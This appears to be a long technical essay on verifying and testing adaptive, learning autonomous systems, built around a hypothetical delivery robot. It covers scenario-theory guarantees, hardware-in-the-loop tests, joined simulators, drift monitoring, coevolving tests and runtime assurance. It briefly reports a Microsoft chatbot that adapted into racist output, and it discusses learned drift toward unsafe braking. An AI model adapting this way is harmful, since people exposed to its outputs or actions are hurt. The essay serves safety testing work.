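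Pairing is also difficult for an adaptive robot, because the company's live data may come from last month's software. *X4Val* (2026) extends the method to unpaired data, including live runs with earlier versions of a system, by training a model to predict the real results. The saving therefore depends on how well the model predicts the new version's results.

### Guarantees for software that adapts

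Mandrioli and Maggio (2021), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, ask what testers can promise about adaptive software. They give up on certainty and use scenario theory, a method from control engineering. The testers run the program *n* times under random conditions, score each run and note the worst score. The chance that a future run will be worse than this is at most *ε*, with confidence 1 − *β*, where

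(1 − *ε*)ⁿ = *β*.

(This *β* is unrelated to the factor in the control-variate formula.) The reasoning is the same as for clean encounters. If more than a fraction *ε* of all possible runs were worse than the worst one seen, the chance that *n* random runs included none of them would be less than (1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

One of their examples is a service that monitors chronically ill patients. It passes requests to several outside providers and learns to favour those that respond reliably. In 500 simulated tests with random failures, the worst average was 2.081 attempts per request. Since 0.98⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.00004, they could say with 99.996% confidence that at least 98% of future runs would average no more than 2.081 attempts. With 250 tests, the confidence would have been 99.36%.

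The formula makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, and the number of tests does not grow with the complexity of the software. For the delivery robot, it also limits how often close passes occur, which is slightly more informative than a count of collisions. If the smallest gap in 30,000 random encounters is 12 centimetres, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the robot comes closer than that to at most 1 person in 10,000.

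Testers can calculate exact confidence limits from simple counts of passes and failures, and the zero-failure bound is one such limit. Mandrioli and Maggio, who present scenario theory as superior to Monte Carlo methods, are therefore too harsh in saying that Monte Carlo results can't show how confident testers should be. Their criticism does apply to averages of scores with an unknown distribution.

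The guarantee holds only if the random tests resemble real use. Another of their experiments compared ways of compressing 160 sports videos. One method's largest error in frame size was about 992,000 bytes, on a video of the highest resolution. Without the videos of that resolution, the largest error would have been 378,000 bytes, and the formula would have given almost the same confidence in that figure. Mandrioli and Maggio acknowledge that this requirement conflicts with the reason people make software adaptive, which is to cope with circumstances they did not foresee, and testers can't draw a random sample of those.

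The tests must also be independent, which is difficult when earlier tests change how the system behaves. If the delivery robot goes through 30,000 simulated encounters in a row, its braking margin in each one depends on those before it. Mandrioli and Maggio suggest leaving a delay between tests of a running system, but this does not help if an encounter affects the robot's margin for months. The company could instead restart the robot before each encounter with a braking margin drawn at random from those its robots in service are using.

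If the company wants to test the learning as well, it has to treat a whole period of learning as one test. If it simulates 30 independent weeks of 1,000 encounters each and none includes a collision, it can claim with 95% confidence that at most 9.5% of weeks include one. If each week with a collision has only one, the upper limit on the collision rate is just under 1 in 10,000 encounters. But a robot that has learned too short a margin may hit several people before it corrects itself. With five collisions in each such week, the upper limit rises to almost 5 in 10,000.

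## Connecting real software, equipment and people

An estimate from 30,000 simulated encounters applies only to the software and equipment used in them. If the company ran a simplified copy of the robot's controller on an office computer, the estimate does not account for the robot's own processor, camera or brakes. Engineers therefore replace simulated parts with real ones, a few at a time. Each replacement removes a source of doubt, but it usually makes the runs slower and harder to repeat.

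### From equations to a robot on a track

*Underwater Simulators Analysis for Digital Twinning* (Ciuccoli, 2024) identifies model-, software- and hardware-in-the-loop tests as the way to connect a simulator with a real underwater vehicle. "In the loop" means the simulator supplies inputs to the part under test and responds to its outputs. For example, if the software commands the robot to brake, the simulated robot slows down and the next simulated image changes accordingly.

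| Test | What is real | Errors it can newly reveal | Speed | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing; the controller is a set of equations | Bad braking rules | Often much faster than real time | Exact, with the same random seeds |
| Software in the loop | The robot's code, on an ordinary computer | Coding mistakes, wrong units, lost messages | Faster than real time if the code allows it | Good, unless parallel programs finish in a different order |
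| Hardware in the loop | The robot's processor, then its sensors or brakes | Missed deadlines, overheating, electrical faults | Real time | Close, but not exact |
| Mixed test | The whole robot on a track, among simulated pedestrians | Wheel slip, vibration, real parts interfering with each other | Real time, plus resetting | Varies with the weather, tyres and battery |

Suppose the vision software needs 0.05 seconds per image on an office computer but 0.15 seconds on the robot's hot processor. At three metres per second, the robot travels an extra 30 centimetres before it reacts. The first two kinds of test can't reveal this delay, because neither uses the robot's processor. The Department of Defense recommends bench tests to check whether an autonomous system makes its decisions in time.

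Testing takes much longer once real equipment is involved. If an encounter lasts ten seconds and the software can run at 20 times real time, one computer can simulate 30,000 encounters in about four hours. A bench with the robot's own processor, running in real time, needs three and a half days. A track would need 1,000 hours, at two minutes per encounter including resetting. So it makes sense to keep the bench and the track for a small selection of runs.

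*Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* (Coley, Fulker and McConachie, 2019) proposes a similar sequence for certifying self-driving cars, from single components up to the whole vehicle. Regulators would first examine a very detailed model of a sensor. Once they had accredited that model, they could use a simplified version in tests of the whole vehicle, which saves a great deal of computing.

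The simplified version needs its own check. Suppose the real camera misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, mostly in bursts when the sun shines into the lens. At ten images a second, five misses in a row leave the robot unable to detect the pedestrian for half a second, during which it travels 1.5 metres at full speed. A simplified model might miss the pedestrian in 10% of images at random. Its average would be right, but its chance of missing a given five images in a row would be only 1 in 100,000, so the most important failure would almost disappear from the simulation.

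In a mixed test, a real vehicle moves among simulated traffic, as in the track experiments of Feng and colleagues. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* describes a test in which real and simulated parts affected each other, and a physical vessel's collision-avoidance function was tested against simulated ships on collision courses. The test exposed the function's limitations without endangering the crew. A mixed test may still bypass some real equipment. For example, if the company adds simulated pedestrians to the robot's data after the camera has produced its image, the test checks the real brakes but not whether the camera can see a person in low sun.

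The company can also try the software on a substitute vehicle first. The Department of Defense describes a progression for aircraft from simulated physics to small, cheap drones, then to a modified fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the aircraft that will carry the software in service. A crash early in this sequence costs little. But a substitute's brakes, weight and delays differ from those of the final vehicle, so a good result may not carry over.

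### The clock problem

The Department of Defense's guidebook distinguishes between models of the machine's decisions, models of its body and sensors, and models of its surroundings. It also distinguishes real-time simulations from faster ones. Tests with people normally have to run in real time, while faster simulations suit tests over very large numbers of conditions. But the department warns that some autonomy software works properly only in real time, and speeding it up may make the results less realistic.

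For example, the delivery robot's camera takes an image every 0.1 seconds, and its software keeps up because it needs only 0.08 seconds to plan a response. If the simulator runs at five times real time on a computer no faster than the robot's, a new image arrives every 0.02 seconds. Planning still takes 0.08 seconds, which is now 0.4 seconds of simulated time. The software can use only one image in four, and the robot travels 1.2 metres between plans instead of 0.3. The simulated robot may therefore hit people whom the real robot would avoid.

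A slow simulator can cause the opposite error. If it runs at a fifth of real time, the software has half a second to process each image, so it meets deadlines that it would miss on the street. Detailed simulators are often slow, so those with the most realistic images may also distort timing the most.

Software timers that use the computer's own clock also cause errors when the simulation runs faster than real time. Suppose the robot stops if it receives no image for half a second. At ten times real time, half a second on the computer's clock is five simulated seconds, so the camera could freeze for two simulated seconds without triggering the stop.

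Engineers can run the simulator and the software alternately. The simulator sends an image, pauses until the software responds, and then advances by a fixed time step. This makes runs repeatable at any speed if the software uses the simulator's clock. It also hides missed deadlines, because the simulator always waits. Engineers can measure the delays on the real processor and add them to the simulated time, but they must repeat the measurements when the software changes.

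Coley and colleagues suggest it could be possible to run millions of simulations in parallel. A thousand computers can finish a million ten-second encounters in under three hours without running faster than real time. If the test needs the robot's own processor, however, the company would have to build a thousand benches to match this.

Parallel runs help less when the robot learns, because each encounter affects the next. At 1,000 encounters a week, a year of learning takes six days to simulate in real time, even if the simulator skips everything between encounters. Adding computers lets the company simulate more possible years at once, but doesn't make any of them finish sooner. If the company changes the learning software every few days, it will never finish simulating a full year with the current version.

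### Joining separate simulators

The robot's manufacturer may have a good simulator of its brakes, while a university has one of pedestrians. Engineers can connect the two instead of rewriting them as one program. The usual standard for this in NATO is the High Level Architecture (HLA). *NATO HLA Verification & Certification*, from the NATO Modelling Simulation Centre of Excellence, calls each connected simulator a federate and the whole group a federation. Huiskamp and van den Berg describe two companion standards, one for the process of building a federation and one for recording what its members have agreed.

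The programs must first synchronise their simulation clocks. Suppose the robot's simulator has reached 5.0 seconds when the other program reports that a pedestrian stepped out at 4.9. The robot should already have started braking, but its simulator can't easily go back. A coordinating program can prevent this by letting each simulator advance only when no other can still send it an earlier event, but the whole federation then runs only as fast as its slowest program.

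A real robot or person can't pause, so once one joins, the simulators have to run in real time, and messages arrive late. If each message takes 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at three metres per second has travelled 60 centimetres by the time the pedestrian simulator receives its position. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second has moved 24 centimetres by the time the robot's simulator receives theirs. The two simulators therefore calculate different gaps between the robot and the pedestrian, and one may record a collision while the other records a near miss. Engineers can reduce the error by predicting positions from the last known speed, but the prediction is worst when someone suddenly stops or turns, which is when the robot most needs an accurate position.

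The programs also have to interpret the data in the same way. *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics* (Loper and Sitterle, 2023) lists mismatched coordinates and differences between real and simulated terrain among the known problems. Technical standards solve some of these, but two programs can still interpret a correctly formatted message differently. If one program defines position as the centre of the robot and the other as its front edge, the calculated gap in front of an 80-centimetre-long robot is wrong by 40 centimetres. If only one program includes a hedge, a pedestrian may behave as if hidden while the robot has a clear view.

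### Valid parts and an invalid whole

Even if the connections work perfectly, a federation of valid simulators may not itself be valid. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for a group of French research and industrial organisations that includes Renault and Stellantis. One reason is that small errors add up, as with the robot's detection delay, brakes and grip.

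One model can also push another outside its valid range, even when neither supplier has made a mistake in its own model. Suppose the university checked its simulated pedestrians only against robots that slow down gently, but the manufacturer's brake model correctly produces some very hard stops. The pedestrians may then react wrongly, and the robot's software will respond to that wrong reaction.

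Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed five frameworks for judging simulation models, including NASA's standard, and found that all were designed for individual models. The frameworks also rely largely on what developers report about their own models, which is a problem when a supplier delivers compiled code and keeps its contents secret. Comparing the whole federation with live data would be more direct, but these data are often unavailable, especially early in the design process.

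The group therefore looked at ways to measure how strongly each part affects the final result, so that engineers know where accuracy matters most. One approach is to vary the models' parameters. For a federation with 50 parameters, changing each one slightly takes 51 runs but shows their effects only near one set of conditions. The Morris method repeats such changes from many random starting points, which takes 1,020 runs for 20 starting points. It ranks the parameters but doesn't measure their interactions precisely. Sobol indices divide the variation in the result among the parameters and their interactions. Estimating them with 1,000 samples takes roughly 52,000 runs, or six days on one computer at ten seconds per run.

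Other methods look for statistical links between the signals that the models exchange. They can work from a single run but generally assume linear relationships. The robot's braking doesn't fit that assumption, because a pedestrian's position affects it only when the pedestrian is close.

Barbedienne and colleagues concluded that none of the seven families of methods they compared was sufficient. A basic difficulty is that most of the methods measure the influence of parameters, while engineers want to know the influence of a whole model. The pedestrian model might have 40 parameters that hardly matter, but also a fixed rule that pedestrians never step backwards. Varying the parameters would not show how much that rule affects the collision rate.

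They suggest borrowing a method from neural network research, in which engineers remove parts of a network to see what changes. Removing a simulator would leave the others without inputs, so engineers would replace it with a cruder version. For instance, the company could replace its simulated pedestrians with ones that walk straight ahead at constant speed and see how much the collision rate changes. The group has not tested this idea, and it would only show how much a model affects the results, not whether the model is accurate.

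### NATO's underwater test environment

NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation in La Spezia, Italy, has built a federation for testing autonomous underwater vehicles, described in *Multidisciplinary standard-based architecture for underwater autonomous systems* (Tremori, Carrera and colleagues, 2018). One simulator models how the vehicles move, another models the sea and seabed, and a third models how noise and delay affect underwater messages. The vehicle's own software has a "back seat" that decides what to do and a "front seat" that controls the motors and sensors. Engineers can replace the front seat with a real vehicle.

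The team added a translation program between the vehicle and the federation. It converts messages between the formats of the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework for robots, and the High Level Architecture. The manufacturer's software is unchanged, so the tests run the same code that the vehicle will run at sea. The translator can add delays or errors, which engineers would have to check for separately.

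In 2016 the team tested the federation with a patrol and docking mission in the centre's harbour. Real equipment at sea worked alongside simulated vehicles, and the team repeated the mission under different environmental settings to find the conditions in which it was safe. They considered the test a successful validation of the core federation, but published no measurements of how closely the simulated vehicles matched real ones. In November 2017 they ran a mine-hunting version over the internet, with some simulators in La Spezia and the rest at the I/ITSEC conference in Orlando, which showed that the connection worked over a long distance. Mine-hunting experts had not completed the final validation when the paper was published.

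The centre later used simulation to assess software that adapts a vehicle's search path during a mine hunt. *Modelling and Simulation Tools for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2019) reports twelve simulated trials in September and October 2018. Twelve trials can show how such software behaves but are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if all twelve had succeeded, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate would have been 22%. The centre was concentrating on algorithms trained beforehand on recorded data, so the work did not cover vehicles that keep learning at sea.

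The same team published a procedure for checking federations. Tremori, Sobrino and colleagues, in *A Verification, Validation and Accreditation Process for Autonomous Interoperable Systems*, argue that existing standards list the necessary activities but give too little practical guidance for joined simulations. Their procedure uses one guide and three templates, and it runs as follows:

1. The team writes down the federation's goals, requirements, design and acceptance criteria.
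2. It plans the tests and the accreditation, names who is responsible, and chooses the referent for the whole federation.
3. Those responsible for each simulator document its purpose, its checks and the data it sends and receives.
4. The team tests the federation and reports the results.
5. The accreditation report recommends whether and how to use it.

The procedure favours testing the federation as a whole wherever possible. This suits the problem Barbedienne and colleagues describe, but it may make faults harder to trace, so the separate reports are still useful.

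The team demonstrated the procedure in September 2017, after carrying out only the first phases. A laptop at a robotics event in Piombino connected securely over the internet to the simulators in La Spezia. The team defined a search area, one simulator placed 100 targets in it at random, and the laptop displayed the scene. The demonstration showed that separate sites could exchange data securely. It did not test whether the simulated mine hunt resembled a real one, or whether the new templates saved work compared with the old ones.

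### Testing people and machines together

The division into live, virtual and constructive simulation came from military training. Loper and Sitterle trace it to a 1991 paper by the American general Paul Gorman, who argued that most training could benefit from some combination of the three. Training is usually meant to change the people while their equipment stays the same, but in a team that includes a learning machine, both the people and the machine may change during the exercise.

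Loper and Sitterle considered putting learning systems in the scheme's unnamed fourth category, simulated people operating real equipment, but decided that the systems' interactions with people were too complicated. They propose also distinguishing simulations with a learning system from those without one, which turns the four combinations of real or simulated people and equipment into eight. Systems whose software stays fixed after training would remain in the old categories. Experimenters could then compare how a team senses, communicates, computes, decides and acts with and without the learning system, for instance by using the same crew in the same simulated vehicle.

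Loper and Sitterle include no category for simulated AI because they think it more sensible to use a copy of the actual software than a cruder imitation. That is reasonable, but a copy may behave differently from the original if its clock runs at another speed or if it lacks what the original has learned. Loper and Sitterle had not yet tried their proposed way of organising experiments. They call for pilot studies and realistic scenarios, and expect new technical problems in connecting the simulations.

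An invented example shows why a delivery robot and its human minder need to be tested together. The minder watches the robot over a video link and can stop it. The robot fails to brake for a person in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and the minder catches 95% of these failures, so the robot hits 0.5 people per 10,000 encounters. The robot then learns to brake better and fails in 1 of 2,000 encounters. The minder now rarely has to act, so he pays less attention and catches 70% of the failures. The robot now hits 1.5 people per 10,000 encounters, three times as many as before, even though its braking has improved.

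Measuring this is slow because, at 1,000 encounters a week, the original robot would need the minder's help only about once a week, so observing 20 such moments would take about 20 weeks. Testers could stage a failure every five minutes, but the minder would soon expect one and stay alert. Importance sampling can correct for the higher frequency of dangerous events, but not for the resulting change in the minder's behaviour.

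The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook keeps the three original categories but gives more detail on what to measure. Testers should check whether people and machines know who is in control and how to hand control over. They should also measure how well each side perceives the situation, understands it and predicts what will happen next, and whether information arrives in time. The tests should cover tired, stressed and overloaded operators as well as fresh ones.

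What testers measure depends on the person's role. When the machine recommends and a person decides, testers mainly check whether the display helps the person make good decisions. When the machine acts under supervision, they test whether it detects problems and raises an alarm, and whether the supervisor responds effectively. When the machine acts unsupervised, they test whether it stays within its instructions. The delivery robot's minder supervises it, so the company should measure how often the robot gives a warning and how often the minder then stops it in time.

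The guidebook lists these methods but reports no experimental results, and it describes the available models and measures of human-machine teams as not yet comprehensive or mature. It also notes that the methods assume people are predictable and machines are stable. A robot that keeps learning is not stable, and the person supervising it may become less predictable as they come to trust it.

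## Testing a system that keeps changing

A test result applies to the version of the system that engineers tested. If the delivery robot learns, its version after *t* encounters is

*version(t) = L(version(0), history(t))*,

where *L* is the learning procedure and *history(t)* is everything the robot has sensed and done since the test. The company measured the collision rate of version(0), but its claim covers a year of later versions. Schumann and Taramarcaz, in *Towards Systematic Testing of Complex Interacting Systems*, point out that an adaptive system seems unpredictable mainly because testers don't know its history. Given the whole history, they could treat it as deterministic. The company therefore has to show that dangerous versions can't arise or are very unlikely, or else notice when one has arisen and respond in time.

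The Department of Defense calls learning in use "dynamic learning" and warns that test results describe such a system only as it was when tested. Besides drift, it lists the problem of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning eventually replaces nearly all of the original training. Like the NASA workshop, it warns that a system can forget rare but highly important situations when everyday use does not include them. The department does not consider these problems widespread yet. It also sees a risk in not using dynamic learning, since an enemy may find an unchanging system easier to exploit.

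### A robot that drifts

In the importance-sampling example, the robot hits 1 in 10 of the people who step out suddenly, which gives a collision rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose roadworks then close a busy bus stop, and for several months nobody steps out. After thousands of uneventful encounters, the robot has shortened its braking margin from 1.2 metres to 0.7. When the bus stop reopens, people step out as often as before, but the robot now hits 4 in 10 of them, which raises its collision rate to 4 in 10,000.

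The company could set an alarm for four collisions in 10,000 encounters. If collisions are independent and happen at an average of *λ* per 10,000 encounters, the chance of exactly *k* is close to

*λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!*

For the drifted robot, *λ* is 4, and the alarm has a 43% chance of missing the change because there are three or fewer collisions. For a robot still at the limit, *λ* is 1 and the chance of a false alarm is 2%. At 1,000 encounters a week, the count takes ten weeks, and the alarm can't go off until the robot has hit four people. It also can't detect the shrinking margin during the roadworks, because nobody steps out.

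Repeating the simulated test every week avoids these accidents. The company could reuse the 30,000 encounters from its original test. An alarm at eight collisions works better than requiring none, because a robot exactly at the limit would collide at least once in 95% of tests.

| Check | False alarm at 1 in 10,000 | Missed drift at 4 in 10,000 | People hit by a drifted robot during the check |
|---|---|---|---|
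| 10,000 real encounters, alarm at four collisions | 2% | 43% | 4 on average |
| 10,000 real encounters, alarm at two collisions | 26% | 9% | 4 on average |
| 30,000 simulated encounters, alarm at eight collisions | 1% | 9% | None |
| 100 simulated sudden steps, alarm at 20 collisions | 0.2% | Under 0.01% | None |

The simulated checks can detect the drift during the roadworks, because simulated pedestrians keep stepping out. At ten seconds per encounter, the weekly test occupies one computer for three and a half days. If the company has 20 robots that each learn separately, it needs ten computers running all the time. Even a false alarm rate of about 1% a week gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

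The 100 sudden steps take only 17 minutes and distinguish the two robots far better, but they help only if the company has guessed which ability would fade.

The company had decided to use the simulator only while the margin was at least one metre. At 0.7 metres, the comparison with reality no longer supports the simulator's results, so the company would need to check the simulator again before trusting a pass in any simulated check.

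### Possible responses

Engineers have several other ways to deal with drift, and they can combine them.

| Response | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and retest | The robot keeps a tested version until a new one passes | A full test for each release | The robot can't adapt between releases |
| Limit adaptation | Engineers fix the permitted range and test its worst cases | Less useful adaptation | Nobody knows how to state such a range for a large neural network |
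| Test the learning | Engineers simulate many possible histories | Very long runs | The simulated histories may omit the one that matters |
| Evolve the tests | New tests concentrate on what the current version finds hard | Constant upkeep | Hard tests do not give a collision rate |
| Test during operation | Engineers monitor and test the system while it works | The public encounters versions with unknown faults | Rare failures may appear first as accidents |
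| Check a digital twin | Engineers compare a matched simulation with incoming data | Sensors, data links and staff | No data arrive about situations that do not occur |
| Runtime assurance | A simple, fixed monitor overrides the robot near a safety limit | Unnecessary stops | It protects only against dangers it can detect |

### Freezing and retesting each version

The robots on the street can run a fixed version of their software while a copy learns from their records overnight. The company tests the copy and installs it if it passes, but keeps the old version in case the new one causes trouble.

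Space engineers already take similar precautions. In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) use the findings of a workshop at the California Institute of Technology to set out a roadmap for highly adaptive spacecraft. They want these spacecraft to accept new software in flight, but only with thorough validation, spare equipment and a way to restore the earlier software. The Perseverance rover on Mars, for example, has redundant computers that reduce the risk of an update.

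A random retest may not reveal that the robot has forgotten something rare. Suppose 1 in 500 encounters involves a running child, and the robot's chance of hitting that child rises to 1 in 100. A test of 30,000 encounters includes about 60 running children, and there is a 55% chance that the robot hits none of them. Even if it hits one, that collision would be hard to notice among the test's other collisions. If the company adds 500 encounters with running children to every retest, the chance that the robot hits none of the children falls below 1%.

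Each test is also another chance for a bad version to pass. If the weekly test misses 9% of versions that are four times over the limit, there is a 61% chance that at least one of ten such versions will pass. The company can reduce this risk by requiring every new version to pass two separate tests, but good versions will then fail more often too.

### Limiting what the system may change

If the company can show that every permitted version is safe enough, it does not have to test each one as it appears. For the braking margin, it might test only the shortest permitted value, if a shorter margin is always more dangerous. That seems likely but needs checking, since a robot that stops too early may trip people behind it.

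The worst conditions determine how much of the margin's range has to be ruled out. According to the earlier formula for a person standing in the robot's path, a robot moving at three metres per second on a grip of 0.2 stops 1.53 metres beyond its estimated stopping point. To avoid contact, its margin would have to exceed 1.53 metres, which rules out most of the range from 0.5 to 2 metres. If the robot slowed to 1.5 metres per second on slippery paving, the error would be only 0.38 metres and the whole range would be acceptable in this test, but the robot would need a reliable way to detect slippery paving.

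Another option is to let the robot lengthen its margin immediately but shorten it only after a test. The robot could still respond to a near miss on the same day, but it could not become less cautious after a quiet summer without the company's approval. After many near misses it might become too slow to deliver parcels on time, but that is a less serious failure.

Ono and colleagues suggest that spacecraft requirements use a System Adaptivity Level to state how adaptable a system or part must be. At level 1, a part might tolerate a stated percentage change in its surroundings. At level 5, it might serve a different kind of objective, and at level 10 an entirely new purpose. They leave the exact definitions to future work. Engineers can test a level 1 part at the extremes of its stated percentage, but they can't list the worst cases at level 10 because nobody has thought of the new purpose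 yet.

### Testing the learning process

The company can test how the robot changes instead of testing each version. Ono and colleagues compare this to checking whether a student can learn rather than what the student already knows. They describe requirements that specify a trigger for change, the system's current state and the behaviour it should reach. For the delivery robot, the trigger might be the return of pedestrians who appear suddenly, the current state a margin of 0.7 metres, and the desired result a margin of at least 1.1 metres within 50 encounters. The approach assumes that a system that adapts well to many such changes will also adapt to related, untested ones.

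Engineers can test the parts of the learning software before simulating months of learning. *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models* (Hänsel, Vogel and Giese, 2018) divides adaptation into four steps: monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. In the delivery robot, monitoring would record close encounters, analysis would decide whether the margin is wrong, planning would choose a new margin, and execution would send it to the brake controller. All four steps share a model of the system's current state.

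In one-way testing, engineers give a step a prepared state and compare its output with the expected answer, which they can do before the rest of the software exists. For example, they might give the analysis step a record with three near misses and check that it marks the margin as too short. In-the-loop testing then feeds the analysis and planning steps a sequence of simulated states that change in response to their decisions. This can reveal errors that build up over time, such as a counter of uneventful encounters that never resets.

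Hänsel and colleagues could not test monitoring and execution separately in this way, because the state model does not directly show what execution did to the real software. They therefore propose sending a state through execution and reading it back through monitoring. If the two states match, both steps probably work, although two errors may have cancelled out. They expect this to become less likely as engineers try more states, but that is true only if the errors are unrelated. If execution shortens every safety margin, turning one metre into 0.8, and monitoring reverses the change, the test will pass for every margin. Measuring where the robot actually stops would expose the error.

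To test the whole learning process, the company can simulate many separate histories. In each one, the robot might learn for six months, or 26,000 encounters. The engineers then freeze it and run the 30,000-encounter test. If the robot passes after every one of 59 random histories, they can say with 95% confidence that it would fail after at most 5% of such histories. This takes 3.3 million encounters, or more than a year on one computer. With enough computers it takes little more than three days, the time needed to simulate one history, because its encounters must run in order.

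The histories must include some that cause drift. If 1 in 100 histories includes a long spell without sudden pedestrians, there is a 55% chance that none of the 59 does. Engineers can add such histories deliberately, but must then estimate how common they are in reality.

### Choosing histories by probability

Schumann and Taramarcaz propose a method for choosing them, which they call structured simulation. They want to find "mis-adaptation", in which the learning software works as programmed but learns something harmful. One of their examples is a Microsoft chatbot that became increasingly racist as it adapted to its conversations.

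Their method starts from one well-calibrated situation and applies changes, each with an estimated probability. For the robot, a month might bring no sudden pedestrians (probability 0.3), new paving (0.2) or a street festival (0.05). The probability of a sequence is the product of its parts. A program then works through the sequences from the most to the least likely:

1. No sudden pedestrians: 0.3
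2. New paving: 0.2
3. No sudden pedestrians for two months: 0.09
4. No sudden pedestrians, then new paving: 0.06
5. New paving, then no sudden pedestrians: 0.06
6. A street festival: 0.05

Engineers who test cases in order of likelihood can stop at any time and know that they have covered the most likely ones. Monte Carlo simulation may repeat common cases many times before it reaches an uncommon one, but its random sampling gives an estimate of the collision rate. An ordered list gives such an estimate only if its cases account for nearly all of the probability.

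The method currently assumes that changes are independent, which can hide drift. Six months in a row without sudden pedestrians would have a probability of 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007, and would come far down the list. But the roadworks that cause one quiet month will probably last into the next. If each quiet month has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.3 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.18, which is about 240 times as high.

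The researchers have connected their software to a commercial traffic simulator and to the Game of Life, a simple simulation. In both cases they evaluated each situation separately. They acknowledge that testing an adaptive system properly requires sequences of situations, which their concept includes but their software does not yet.

### Letting the tests evolve

A fixed set of tests becomes less useful as a system learns. The system may pass them all and still have weaknesses elsewhere, or it may fit its behaviour too closely to the tests. In *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) propose "scenario coevolution", in which the tests and the system develop together. A program searches for situations that the system handles badly. The system trains on them, and the program then has to find harder ones. Engineers spend less time writing individual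 tests and more time building the program that generates them.

In this approach, a scenario records the situation, the system's behaviour, whether it met its goal and a score. For example, a child runs out from behind a van, the robot brakes and avoids contact, and the score is the remaining gap of 0.8 metres. As the robot improves, the engineers may raise the required gap to one metre. They also keep tests that the robot has already mastered, to guard against it forgetting earlier improvements as it learns.

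The formal definition is weaker than this advice. Gabor and colleagues call a new set of tests at least as hard as the old one if, for every old scenario, some new scenario has at least as good a result in both goal and score. The definition does not compare the situations, so engineers could replace the running child with an adult standing in plain view, require a gap of two metres, and still satisfy it. Keeping every valid old test avoids this problem, but the set then grows with each round.

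The company can't reuse training scenarios as evidence, just as it can't reuse the data used to fit a simulator. It needs to reserve some scenarios that neither the robot nor the search program ever trains on, and a separate random sample for estimating the collision rate.

Gabor and colleagues propose eventually installing the test program alongside the system, so that testing continues while the system is in use. They expect learning at the customer's site to be less drastic than learning in the laboratory, since the customer's robot will encounter only a small part of what the designers prepared it for. The company has to choose when to stop training in the laboratory, because a robot that has adapted very closely to simulated streets may be less able to adjust to real ones.

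### Testing during operation

Some checks have to wait until the system is in use, because designers can't foresee every state it will reach. Tamura, Villegas and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Practical Runtime Verification and Validation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, argue that the system itself must then do part of the verification and validation. Engineers can check every configuration beforehand if there are only a few, but if the system can reach a very large number, each adaptation needs a check when it happens.

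They define a "viability zone" as the set of states in which the system still meets its requirements. The delivery robot's zone depends on the conditions as well as the margin. As calculated earlier, a margin of 0.5 metres satisfies the half-metre rule at a grip of 0.6 but not at 0.3. A monitor that checked only for a margin above 0.5 metres would therefore miss the danger on wet leaves.

The zone also changes when the requirements change. Tamura and colleagues give the example of an online shop that adds computing capacity during busy seasons. Its managers first set targets for the number of orders it can process, then later add a limit on response time, which is 10% lower for premium customers. The original checks only count orders, so the system needs new checks that measure response time. Tamura and colleagues want software to generate these checks automatically, but the generator would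 also have to be verified.

The Department of Defense expects autonomous systems to need testing after acceptance, partly because many severe failures are too rare to appear before then. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular tests in realistic scenarios and teams that try to make the system fail. These measures require permanent staff and equipment, can interrupt normal work and raise questions about the privacy of recorded data.

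For the delivery robot, near misses give an earlier warning than collisions. Suppose that in 20 of every 10,000 encounters the robot passes within 30 centimetres of a person while moving, and that drift raises this to 60. An alarm set to go off at nine near misses in 2,000 encounters would go off 2% of the time without drift and would miss the drift 16% of the time. This takes two weeks instead of ten. The company could also read the braking margin from the robot's memory every night, which would reveal the change before any near miss.

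The company can limit the harm from a faulty version by introducing it gradually. The drifted version would hit about eight people a week if it ran on all 20 robots, but an average of 0.4 a week if it ran on one. However, one robot would usually run for more than a week without a collision, so the trial would be slow to reveal the fault.

Ono and colleagues call the equivalent for spacecraft "test-while-you-fly". A rover on a planet's surface can try a new ability in small steps, with time for engineers to respond, but a probe flying past a moon must get its manoeuvres right the first time. A pedestrian encounter is more like the flyby, because it lasts a few seconds and the robot can't repeat it after a mistake.

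### Checking a digital twin against new data

If the company keeps a digital twin of the delivery robot, the robot could report its speed, load and stopping distances each day for comparison with the twin's predictions. If individual stops differ from the predictions with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, the average difference over 100 stops has a standard error of 0.08 metres. Worn brakes that add 0.3 metres to every stop would usually be detectable after one day.

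A difference alone does not show whether the robot changed or the simulator was wrong. The company can separate these causes by running the twin with both the current software and the version it originally tested. Suppose the robot now stops an average of 0.6 metres from people, and the twin predicts 0.7 metres with the current software and 1.2 with the tested version. The reality gap is about 0.1 metres, and the software change accounts for the other 0.5. This is only an estimate, because the pedestrians in the recordings reacted to the current robot and might have moved differently around the old one.

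Engineers often adjust a twin to fit new data, but this can hide a problem with the robot. If a program refits the twin every night, the twin may keep matching the robot closely while the robot becomes more dangerous. The company should compare each day's data with the twin before adjusting the twin, and keep a record of every adjustment. If the adjustments keep lengthening the simulated stopping distance by small amounts, the robot's brakes may be worn.

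During the roadworks, the twin would receive plenty of data about calm pedestrians but none about pedestrians who move suddenly. It could predict every real encounter correctly and still be wrong about the encounters that will matter when the bus stop reopens. The company would have to collect the missing data with a dummy on a test track.

### Runtime assurance

A runtime assurance system monitors the robot and takes control when the robot nears a safety limit. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software. For the delivery robot, it might be a small program that applies the brakes whenever an object comes closer than the stopping distance plus a fixed half metre. Because the program doesn't learn, the company can verify it thoroughly once and keep using it as the rest of the software changes.

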